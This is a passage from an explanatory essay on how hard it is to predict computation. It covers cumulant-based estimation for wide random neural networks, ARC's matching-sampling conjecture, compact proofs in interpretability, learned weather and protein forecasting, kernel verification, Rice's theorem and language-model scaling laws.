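An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Here every layer has n neurons. The inputs are drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The weights are also random, but the method estimates the average output over the inputs for one particular set of weights.

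### Cumulants, layer by layer

The method follows a summary of how the signals in each layer are distributed, made up of cumulants, rather than following individual inputs. A signal's first-order cumulant is its mean. The second-order cumulant of two signals is their covariance, which measures how they vary together, and a signal's covariance with itself is its variance.

Higher orders follow from a general rule. To get the average of a product of signals, list every way of dividing the signals into groups, multiply the cumulants of the groups in each case, and add up the results. For two signals this gives

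average of XY = κ(X) κ(Y) + κ(X, Y)

so the covariance κ(X, Y) is the part that the means do not account for. A third-order cumulant is the part of the average of XYZ that means and covariances leave over. For signals that jointly follow a bell curve, every cumulant above the second order is zero.

The second-order version of the method repeats three steps for each layer:

1. Calculate the means and covariances of the neurons' totals. If μ is the list of means coming in, Σ the table of covariances and W the weights, the new ones are Wμ and WΣWᵀ.
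2. Treat each total as a bell curve, and use a formula to find its mean and variance after ReLU.
3. For each pair of different neurons, multiply the covariance of their totals by the probability that the first total is positive and by the same probability for the second.

For example, a layer with two inputs has one neuron with weights 0.6 and 0.8 and another with weights 1 and 0. Both totals have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. After ReLU, each signal has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. Each total is positive half the time, so step 3 gives a covariance of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, while the true value is 0.18. If a neuron in the next layer takes the first signal minus half of the second, its total has mean 0.199 and an estimated variance of 0.276. The bell-curve formula then gives an average output of 0.324, while the correct average is 0.261.

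The error is large because a combination of two signals doesn't look much like a bell curve. In a layer of 256 neurons, each total combines 256 signals that are mostly weakly related, so the approximation is far better. Step 3 is also more accurate, because the covariance between different neurons is typically on the order of 1/√n, or about 0.06 at this width, and the step is off by only about 2% for a covariance of that size.

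For greater accuracy, the method can also track third- and fourth-order cumulants. If K is the highest order tracked, the squared error falls as 1/nᴷ as the width n grows. Higher orders require more computation, since 256 signals have 65,536 second-order cumulants and about 17 million third-order ones, counting repeats. A "factorized" version stores the third and higher orders more compactly, which reduces the computation by a factor of about n.

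Step 2 handles the variances separately because step 3 fails when a neuron is paired with itself. In the example, step 3 would give a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341. When Wu and colleagues left out this correction and a similar one, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

### How much work it saves

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers, the factorized method reaches a squared error of order ε² in time proportional to

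n / ε²

as long as ε² is at most about 1/n². Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs, each with about n² multiplications per layer, so it takes time proportional to n²/ε². The method therefore saves a factor of n in total work, ignoring constants. The proof assumes that the activation functions are polynomials, though the team expects it to extend to others.

The theorem does not specify how wide a network must be before the reduction in computation appears, so the team tested ReLU networks of width 256, using 17 billion samples per network to establish the true averages. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the method did about 1,000 times better than sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four, they did 10 to 100 times better. With eight, the versions that included fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling.

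The method's error grows with network depth, unlike sampling's. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) conjectures that with L hidden layers, the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ. The comparison also counts arithmetic operations rather than running time, and the paper acknowledges that its unoptimized code often takes longer to run than sampling.

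A few weeks after publishing the method, the Alignment Research Center opened a public contest to find better algorithms. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* said the organizers strongly expected the best ones to avoid sampling entirely. The first competitive round used networks of width 256 with 32 layers. In that round, however, the best published methods used forms of sampling, according to *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey from August 2026. The benefit of adding third-order cumulants shrank from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32.

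Analysis still helped some of the entries that sampled. One strong entry used a quick second-order calculation to find neurons that were almost always on or almost always off, then used its samples on the rest. The top teams on the leaderboard published nothing, so outsiders don't know whether they sampled. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* announced networks of width 1,024 with 16 layers for the next round. Cumulants should work better on these networks because the ratio of depth to width falls from 1/8 to 1/64.

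### Rare events and a training test

Sampling works worst when the event is rare. With 5,695 samples, an event with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly not appear, so the estimate will be zero. To test this case, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if the total exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the total exceeds 3.

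The third-order method used about as much computation as 5,695 forward passes. Its relative error stayed below 30% for probabilities as low as about 1 in 570,000, a hundred times below what sampling could detect with that much computation. It beat all the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times below that point. This is the most promising result for safety, since the failures that matter most may be too rare to turn up in testing. But the "failure" here is a large number in a random network, which is much easier to define than a harmful answer.

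The estimates are also differentiable, so one can calculate how a small change to any weight would alter them. They can therefore replace samples in training. The team used them to distill a random teacher network of width 16 into a student of width 8. They used gradient descent to lower the estimated average difference between the two networks, without running either on an example. This worked, but slightly less well than ordinary distillation with the same amount of computation, possibly because the student's weights stop being random as soon as training starts.

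The method's main limit is that training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the method can't identify which ones. In a random network, the largest departures from a bell curve are the low-order ones, so the method can safely drop the rest. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) described tests on trained transformers with one to four layers, where methods that used the models' internals beat naive sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs. Some of these methods still run the model, so the tests don't show that analysis alone is enough for trained networks.

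The other limit is that the method predicts averages. It takes less work than thousands of forward passes, but it still goes through the layers in order and saves nothing for someone who wants the network's output for a single input. Like the laws for the pressure of a gas, it is a pocket of reducibility and doesn't contradict Wolfram's claim about individual outputs.

### The conjecture about matching sampling

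The Alignment Research Center believes that analysis can do as well as sampling for any network, trained or not. Its paper *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls this the matching sampling principle. Loosely, the principle is that every type of network has an estimator that takes the weights and an "explanation" about as long as the weights or shorter. In the time it takes to run 1/ε² samples, the estimator estimates the average output at least as accurately as those samples would. It must also be mechanistic, meaning that it never relies on the assumption that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones.

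Suppose a mechanistic estimator starts from a default guess of 0, checks 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. The mechanistic estimator returns 100/2ⁿ, because it keeps the default of 0 for the other inputs until it is given a reason to treat them as similar. If the network always outputs 1, there should be a reason in its structure, and the explanation has to include it.

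As stated so far, the principle allows an explanation that just contains the answer. To prevent this, the center splits the input into two parts. The estimator must predict the average over the second part for a randomly chosen value of the first, so a short explanation can't list all the answers in advance.

The intuition behind the principle comes from cases such as a circuit that has 100 yes-or-no inputs and outputs 1 on 49% of input combinations, when a simple calculation predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. It may arise because two parts of the circuit share an input and are therefore correlated, and then the explanation can include that correlation. Or perhaps only ten of the inputs matter and the 49% is an accident, and then the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of those ten. Either way, the estimator needs no more computation than sampling does.

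Analysis that uses a network's structure can also take much less computation than sampling. If a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing it once by sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs, but three million runs are enough to estimate the probability of each condition separately.

An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so a second version of the principle concerns training. Under this version, every training method has a companion program that runs alongside training and builds the explanation step by step, using a similar amount of computation. Cryptographic constructions show that, under widely believed assumptions, some networks can have rare behavior that no efficient analysis of the finished weights will find. The center hopes to handle such cases by recording each piece of structure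 when training adds it.

Wu and colleagues note that this conjecture, if true, would let someone estimate how often one chess network beats another without playing any games. A clear refutation would be a network and a training process for which every mechanistic estimator does worse than sampling, even with the full training history. But the center has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so defenders could dispute a counterexample. The conjecture is also hard to confirm. In Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher giving a personal view admits that the group does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning structure into a better estimate, and writes that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

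A stronger conjecture has already failed. The center had hoped that analysis could always do strictly better than sampling, as measured by cumulative squared error, which is roughly the sum of the squared errors as the computing budget grows. For sampling this sum is infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The conjecture was that a mechanistic estimator could always keep it finite. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues had achieved this on several problems, including estimating what fraction of choices satisfies a random list of conditions like those in 3-SAT. But in December 2026 their paper *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* reported a counterexample that an internal OpenAI model had found. The weaker principle remains open.

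Another of the center's conjectures, the computational no-coincidence conjecture, concerns the limits of interpretability. It is roughly that if a network has a property that would be very unlikely by chance, there is a structural reason for it. To test this, researchers need networks for which they know what chance would produce. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose wide random networks whose activation function averages to zero over a standard normal distribution. They prove that the outputs of such networks are nearly independent, so a striking pattern among them would need an explanation. Tanh meets the condition, but ReLU meets it only after a shift.

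None of this would necessarily help people understand a network. The explanation could be as long and as hard to read as the list of weights, since only the estimator has to use it.

### A network that does clock arithmetic

Other researchers have looked for explanations that people can follow. Wolfram saw no identifiable mechanism in his trained systems, but in 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found one in a small transformer. They had trained it on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. If that number is 59, then 40 + 30 gives 11.

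Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, summarize what the earlier work found. The network represents each number as a position on a circle, using sines and cosines, and does this for a handful of rotation speeds, or frequencies. For inputs a and b, each frequency k contributes a score of

cos(k(a + b − c))

to each possible answer c, where k is a whole number times 2π/59. For 40 + 30, the answer 11 leaves 59, a whole number of turns, so it gets the top score of 1 at every frequency. At any single frequency, two wrong answers score 0.994, which is nearly as much. But these near misses differ from one frequency to the next, so the right answer wins once the network adds the scores.

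Some networks learn a variant called the "pizza" algorithm, which averages the two positions instead of multiplying the signals. This scales the score by |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, so a frequency contributes almost nothing when the two positions are on opposite sides of the circle. Networks trained on the same task can therefore reach the same answers in different ways.

As long as the network is accurate, the mechanism provides an exact shortcut for predicting single outputs, because adding two numbers and taking the remainder requires far less total computation than a forward pass. Anyone who knew the task could have used this shortcut without studying the network's internals, but understanding the mechanism also gives a reason to trust the network on untested inputs and a way to look for inputs where it might fail.

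### Shorter proofs from better understanding

Plausible explanations of a network's weights are easy to invent, so researchers need a way to check whether they are true. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned explanations into proofs that a network's accuracy is at least a certain value. A good explanation should make the proof shorter without lowering the guaranteed accuracy much.

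Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention layer, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. A trained network gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next one down, then copies the number it attends to most. The direct way to prove its accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ inputs, nearly 17 million of them. This requires no understanding of the mechanism, but it becomes impossible for longer lists.

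A second proof uses the fact that the network's parts contribute separately to its output. If the network handles 5, 5, 60, 20 and 9, 9, 60, 20, along with a few similar lists, it must also handle 5, 9, 60, 20. The proof therefore only needs to check lists with at most three different numbers, which reduces the number of lists from the order of 64⁴ to the order of 64³. A third group of proofs also relies on the attention mechanism and avoids checking every combination of three numbers.

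The table shows averages over the 151 networks. "Unexplained dimensions" is the number of free values someone would still have to measure to describe a network's behavior fully, given what the proof assumes about the network's structure.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Use the separate parts | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
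| Also use the attention mechanism | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, with cruder bounds | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The last two rows differ only in how they handle a sum of two terms. The better one first separates out the average of a term that barely changes, so only the deviations from that average need a worst-case bound. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks whose attention was closer to the simple description. The length and strength of a proof therefore give a rough measure of how good an explanation is.

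Sampling is a better way to estimate accuracy than the proofs are. Testing ten thousand random lists would take little compute and give the accuracy to within about a tenth of a percentage point. But unlike the proofs, sampling can't provide a guarantee that covers every input.

The guarantees get weak because networks contain small irregularities with no apparent pattern. These mostly cancel in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst combination unless there is a known reason it can't occur. When Gross and colleagues approximated the matrices behind the attention scores one at a time, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. Chen and colleagues found that rounding errors partly cancel between the layers of a trained language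 model, which suggests that this cancellation matters in large models too.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists several studies that followed and recommends compact proofs as a way to judge any explanation of a network's mechanism. One of the follow-ups returned to modular addition. Earlier researchers had explained what went into and came out of the network's ReLU layer, but they had checked the layer itself only by running it on every input. Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral:

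∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs once around the circle. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve, as in a school exercise on numerical integration. The right-hand side is the score that the network needs. Using this account, the team could put a limit on the layer's approximation error without trying all 3,481 pairs of inputs. The work grows with the number of neurons plus the number of possible answers, here 512 and 59, instead of with the number of neurons times the number of pairs. The same pattern appeared in another 150 networks.

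Progress beyond such examples has been slow. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026), released in January 2026, is a collection of tiny networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks, meant as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand networks completely. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest that the center considers more or less fully understood has 32. The next largest that its researchers put substantial effort into has 432, and they could not fully explain it.

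## Learned forecasts of weather and protein structure

Attempts to predict or explain networks from their weights have succeeded mainly with small or random ones. But a network can also be a shortcut for predicting another system. The best-known examples forecast the weather and predict the shapes of proteins, two problems where the obvious method is to simulate the physics step by step.

### Six hours at a time

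A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and stores the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure in each cell. It uses the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate how these values change over a time step of much less than an hour, with approximate formulas for anything smaller than a cell, such as a single cloud. Repeating this calculation until the model reaches the day of the forecast requires a supercomputer.

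A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, give the general form as

state at time t + Δt = network(state at time t)

where Δt is usually 6 to 24 hours. The network learns from about 40 years of reconstructed global weather. To forecast further ahead, it takes its own output as the next input.

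*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind Google DeepMind's current models. Each weather state has 84 values at each of about a million points on the globe, or roughly 87 million numbers. The network takes the two latest states and produces the one six hours later, so a 15-day forecast needs 60 forward passes. The main part of the network has 24 layers, so the forecast passes through 1,440 of these layers in sequence. This takes just under a minute on a single TPU, Google's AI chip. To get a range of possible futures, the team feeds 32 random numbers into the network at each step and repeats the forecast many times.

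The US weather agency NOAA has compared its learned model with its conventional one. According to CBS News, the learned model produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, using 0.3% of the computing resources the conventional model needs. The 0.3% excludes training. DeepMind's system consists of four networks, and each took 490 chip-days to train. The same computing time would produce about 2.8 million 15-day forecasts, enough for 1,000 forecasts four times a day for nearly two years.

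The learned models still depend on simulation. Their training data come from a physics-based model continually corrected with observations, and a conventional system estimates the starting state for each forecast. The learned models also reach day 15 step by step, but they need fewer steps because each one covers much more time.

### The hurricane record

DeepMind published its hurricane results in Nature in August 2026, in a paper that Google lists as *Operational Tropical Cyclone Forecasting with AI*. The company's own summary, *WeatherNext* (Google DeepMind, 2026), says the team trained the model on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 storms, then tested it on storms from 2023 and 2024. On average, its three-day forecasts of a storm's track, strength and wind extent were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain that would have taken about a decade at the pace of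 the past 20 years.

The 2026 hurricane season tested DeepMind's model on new storms. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports error figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center. Through September 6, the model had beaten the center's official track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days. It also beat every other public model in the comparison, which did not include the European ones. On storm strength, it did only about as well as the official forecasts, and a method that blends several models and corrects their biases did better.

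The official forecast is slightly easier to beat on accuracy because forecasters change it gradually. A track that swings back and forth every six hours is hard to use when planning an evacuation, and Lowry notes that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep the track steady. DeepMind's early tracks for Hurricane Lowell jumped around far more than the official ones, but their average error was much lower.

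*New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that in October, DeepMind's model predicted the time of Hurricane Isaias's landfall to within a few hours, three days ahead. The main European and American physics-based ensembles (sets of forecasts with slightly different starting points) had the storm arriving at least a day late and too far west. This is only one storm, but the result fits those for the season.

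The gain in forecasting storm strength is more surprising than the gain in forecasting tracks, because DeepMind's model uses grid cells 28 kilometers wide. Large air currents steer a hurricane, so a coarse model might be expected to predict its path. Its strength depends on small-scale processes around the core, and meteorologists had assumed that forecasting it well required very fine grids.

### Why longer steps can work better

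Chaos limits every weather forecast because nobody can measure the starting state perfectly. Extra computing can't remove that limit, so the limit is not evidence that the weather is computationally irreducible.

In the real atmosphere, errors grow fastest at the smallest scales and then spread to larger ones, so each improvement in measurement extends forecasts by less than the one before. Meteorologists call this the real butterfly effect. Learned weather models lack it. Hassanzadeh and colleagues looked for the reason in a standard toy model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained networks of identical design on data with different amounts of detail. Networks trained on all the variables at the shortest time step reproduced something like the butterfly effect. But their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained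 on only the slow variables, at time steps ten times as long.

They found the same pattern in Pangu-Weather, a learned model with four versions that use different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the version with 1-hour steps for only 2.0 days. This comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the 1-hour version also has to run 24 times as often, which gives its own mistakes more chances to build up. The toy model gives clearer evidence because they could measure how fast small errors grew in it. In the network trained on coarse data, small errors grew about one-eighth as fast as in the true system.

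Hassanzadeh and colleagues' proposed explanation is that a network can learn the average effect of small, fast processes on large ones without tracking the small ones. This is coarse-graining, as in Israeli and Goldenfeld's work on cellular automata, except that it is approximate and keeps features people want to know about.

Networks have learned to forecast the weather from 40 years of records, whereas one earlier estimate held that forecasting from past weather alone would take 10³⁰ years. That estimate assumed that a forecaster would search for a past day almost identical to today and see what came next. A network that learns a smooth rule from one state to the next doesn't need a near-identical day, and it can apply what it learned from a storm in one region to another. This difference in required data is strong evidence that large-scale weather is far simpler to predict than it might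 have been.

### Blurred averages

The choice of training objective can make forecasts too mild. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit a town, with winds of 50 meters per second, or miss it, with winds of 10. A network trained to minimize squared error will forecast the average, 30, which will be wrong in either case.

Training over several steps at once can have a similar effect. In *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts*, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts found that this training made a model's hurricane tracks more accurate but left its storms much too weak. A version without the multi-step training kept most of the improvement in tracks and had a much smaller bias in strength.

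DeepMind's method deals with averaging by scoring two forecasts together. If the forecasts are x₁ and x₂ and the outcome is y, the score to minimize is

½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

In the example, a network that always forecasts 30 scores 20. A network that picks 10 or 50 at random for each of its two forecasts scores 40 when both are wrong, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise, so it averages 10. Lower scores are better, so training favors a set of distinct, realistic forecasts over a single averaged one.

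### Protein structure without folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a particular shape. To simulate the folding, a computer calculates the forces on every atom and moves the atoms in time steps of about two millionths of a billionth of a second. Simulating a protein that folds in a thousandth of a second would take about 500 billion steps.

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the position of each atom in a folded protein without simulating the folding. Its inputs include the protein's sequence and related sequences from other organisms. The related sequences hold clues to the structure because, when two parts of the chain touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes along with a compensating mutation in the other. The network learned to use such clues from structures that biologists had already determined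 by experiment.

AlphaFold 2 takes less total work and fewer sequential steps than the simulation, but it predicts only the chain's final structure, not how the chain folds into it. An endpoint can be much easier to predict than a path. For example, a marble dropped into a bowl comes to rest at the bottom whatever route it takes. Natural proteins are also a special group, because a chain that didn't fold reliably would seldom be useful to an organism. AlphaFold 2's success is therefore better evidence for the first premise of the case for reducibility, that the functions useful in the world are simple, than for any claim about molecules in general.

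### Wolfram's reading

Wolfram discusses both problems in *Can AI Solve Science?* He suspects that networks do well on proteins partly because people judge the results by human standards, such as whether the general shape is right. He also thinks that the networks match pieces of a protein to pieces in the training data and stitch them together. But he allows that they have probably found pockets of reducibility that nobody knew about. Outside those pockets he expects surprises. In his examples, the predictions fit simple-looking proteins well and complicated ones often much less well, and he doubts that they would hold up for random chains of amino acids. (He concedes that random chains may be an unfair test.)

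Wolfram supports this with small experiments. A network with 59 layers, trained on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, continued the simple parts of the pattern correctly but got the complicated parts only vaguely right. Another network predicted the paths of three bodies moving under gravity less accurately as the paths became more complicated. He counts this second failure as evidence that the three-body problem is irreducible.

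That evidence is weak. Networks also fail to learn long parity rules, which take only a few additions to compute, so a failure may be due to the training rather than the problem. Wolfram also asked for the whole solution at once, whereas the weather models take 60 steps. And his account fits either outcome, because a success can count as a pocket of reducibility and a failure as irreducibility. He says that people mostly don't know in advance where the pockets are.

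Wolfram predicted that networks would do well on whatever aspects of the weather happened to be reducible, and that anything else would require explicit computation, "perhaps impractically much of it". Networks have since proved able to predict hurricane tracks and, to a large extent, hurricane strength. People very much want to know both, which counts against his more general doubt that the pockets of reducibility will include the things people want to know.

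### Unfamiliar cases

His expectation that errors grow outside familiar cases has held up better, at least for proteins. In 2024 Devlina Chakravarty and colleagues tested versions of AlphaFold on proteins that switch between two folds. AlphaFold predicted both folds for 35% of the proteins that were probably in its training data, but succeeded on only one of seven confirmed cases outside it. Seven is a small sample, but the researchers also found signs that some of the successes came from memorized structures.

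The evidence from weather is more mixed. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that three learned models underestimated record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and that the errors grew with the margin by which the record was broken. They concluded that such models have a structural difficulty with unprecedented events. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues reply in *Beyond the record* (2026) that those models each gave a single forecast close to an average. Even a perfect forecast of the average will underestimate the extremes on days selected because they turned out to be extreme.

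A test on the weather of 2022 compared four learned ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. The score counted only the part of a forecast beyond the local record for that month. The table shows how much lower the learned models' errors were.

| Type of record | Two days ahead | Ten days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18% to 34% | 2% to 10% |
| Cold | 34% to 41% | 9% to 17% |

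Three of the four also did better on wind records, while the smallest did worse.

The heat result is weaker than it looks. About 99% of the improvement in DeepMind's two-day forecasts came from occasions when no record fell, because the model gave fewer or milder false alarms. On the heat records that did occur, its forecasts were 3% worse than the physics-based ones. The other three learned models also generally lost their advantage at the threshold for a heat record when Van Velthoven and colleagues checked the forecasts against a different estimate of the actual weather. The cold result is stronger, because all four learned models had smaller errors on the most extreme cold records that actually occurred.

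A local record is also a fairly mild test of extrapolation, because the networks train on the whole globe and a temperature that is new for one town in May may be common somewhere else. Hurricanes are rare, but the training data includes them, and learned models forecast them well. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), a study of 178 tropical cyclones, found that two operational learned models beat the physics-based ensemble by a larger margin near cyclones than across the globe as a whole. Storms stronger than any in the training data are harder, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues still list them among the known failures of learned models.

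### A predictable atmosphere and an unexplained network

These systems show that a network can reduce parts of nature to a shorter computation, but they don't show that people can do the same to the network. DeepMind's model forecasts the weather with less computation than simulating the atmosphere, but nobody has a method that gives the model's exact forecast for a new storm with much less work than running it.

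No one can fully explain why the model works. Google DeepMind calls it an open research question how the model gets such accurate results from such coarse data. *WP-MIP* (2026), a project that compares weather models, similarly notes that learned models predict the tropics impressively without explicitly representing the interaction between large atmospheric waves and rising moist air. That interaction is the source of most of the predictability in the tropics over several days.

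One experiment suggests that the networks are doing something different from solving the equations. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network to run the weather backwards, and it gave useful results for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for its forward-running counterpart. A physical simulation can't do this because friction and mixing smooth out differences as time goes forward, so even tiny errors grow rapidly in reverse. The network can do it because its coarse version of the atmosphere has lost most of the fine detail in which those errors grow.

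People wrote the equations in physics-based models, by contrast, and can say which process each one represents, but they still have to run the model to get a forecast. It is therefore possible to explain the parts of a system without having a shortcut through it, and vice versa. NOAA now runs an ensemble that combines physics-based and learned models.

Some of the networks' behavior is easy to predict, though. Learned models persistently make storms too weak. This error is so regular that the correction described by Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (2026) can remove much of it without any understanding of what happens inside the network. Lowry reports that in tests on 2025 storms, the correction cut the European model's error in storm strength by a factor of three.

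DeepMind's three-day forecasts of a storm's position are off by around 100 kilometers on average, but a forecaster can't tell from that figure whether a particular run has a much larger error. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center says that individual models can "wildly flip" their forecasts from one run to the next. The center's specialists therefore compare several models with live aircraft and satellite data, and use their own judgment to decide which ones to trust for a given storm.

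## Conventional software and AI agents in operation

A weather network gets its structure from training, whereas engineers choose the structure of conventional software and can make it easier to predict. Doing so takes extra design work and sometimes makes the program slower.

### Modules with narrow interfaces

In 1962 the economist Herbert Simon described a structure that makes prediction easier. He called a system nearly decomposable if the parts within each subsystem affect one another strongly and the subsystems affect one another only weakly. His example was a building where thick walls separate the rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. The temperature evens out quickly within a room and slowly between rooms. We can therefore treat each room separately when predicting the next few minutes, and we need only one average temperature per room to predict the next day.

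Suppose there are 10 rooms with 100 cubicles each. A table of how every cubicle affects every other has a million entries. Separate tables for each room have 100,000 entries in total, and a table for the room averages has 100, so prediction takes much less work. This is coarse-graining, like the kind Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for in cellular automata, except that here the architect built it in.

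Programmers get a similar benefit by dividing a program into modules that exchange only a few kinds of data. A payroll program can get the number of working days in a month from a calendar module without depending on how that module counts them. A program with 100 modules has 4,950 pairs of modules that could affect each other. If each module exchanges data with only three others, that leaves 150 pairs to check.

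The benefit disappears if modules affect each other in ways their interfaces don't show, for instance if one program overwrites memory that another is using. An operating system's kernel, which controls the memory and the processor, is meant to prevent this.

### A kernel with a proof

In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced that they had formally verified a kernel called seL4. Formal verification means proving that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it should do, for every possible input. The team specified how the kernel should respond to each request, then proved that its code never does anything the specification doesn't allow, with a computer checking every step of the proof.

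The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. Writing it took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20 person-years, of which 9 went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. It is about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of C. Testing and other checks had found 16 defects before the team began to verify the C code, and verification found another 144.

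The original proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware all worked correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. A specification can also permit something its designers would not have wanted.

Even with a verified kernel, anyone who wants the exact contents of memory after a billion instructions has to execute them. But a further proof from 2011 lets users know in advance that one program can't change another's data without permission, provided they set up the system correctly. In Wolfram's terms this is a pocket of reducibility, but the designers chose the property first and then built a system for which they could prove it.

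### Rice's theorem

A proof of this kind takes years, so a program that checked other programs automatically would be useful. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice published a theorem showing that no such checker can give the correct answer for every program. The theorem covers any property of what programs compute, as opposed to how their code is written, as long as some programs have the property and others don't.

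Suppose, for example, that a checker could determine whether any given program ever outputs the number 7. Take any program P, and write a program Q that runs P, discards its output and then outputs 7. Q outputs 7 if and only if P finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that. P might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. The checker would then settle Goldbach's conjecture, that no such number exists, without any number theory.

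A particular program can still be easy to predict despite Rice's theorem. For example, a program whose only line is "output 7" outputs 7. The theorem also doesn't rule out a checker that sometimes answers "unknown", and programmers can choose to write only programs that are easy to check. The seL4 team avoided some features of C to make its code easier to check.

The theorem also doesn't apply to a single forward pass of a neural network, because the pass always finishes and the input has a maximum length. A checker could in principle try every input, but a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^5,000 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, which is too many to try in practice. The theorem applies to an idealized system that runs a language model in a loop with unlimited memory and time, since such a system can carry out any computation.

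### Scaling laws

Nobody has a specification for most of what a language model does, so developers rely on regularities they have measured. The best-known regularities concern the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If a model gave 50% to one correct token and 5% to another, the two values are 0.69 and 3.00, and the loss is 1.84.

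A scaling law is a formula that relates the loss to the size of the model and the amount of training. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. With ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens, which takes about 100 times as much computation, it gives 1.81. Another tenfold increase in both would bring it to 1.75, about half the previous improvement.

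Such formulas save a great deal of computation. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted the final loss of GPT-4 from smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. This is a shortcut for only one question about a training run, but an important one for a company about to spend a large sum on the run.

In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed part of Hoffmann's data and got noticeably different constants for the curve. With their constants, the first hundredfold increase in computation would lower the loss by 0.09 instead of 0.12. The loss is also an average over many tokens, so it doesn't show which new tasks the model will be able to do. A drop from 1.94 to 1.81 means that the model's typical probability for the right token rises from about 14% to 16%. Nguyen (2026) adds in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that regularities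 of this kind usually hold only in closely related settings, unlike the laws of physics.

### The change in 2026

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. The data covered 13 models, all tested on the same set of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed using loss to compare developers' progress and inform shared safety standards. Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

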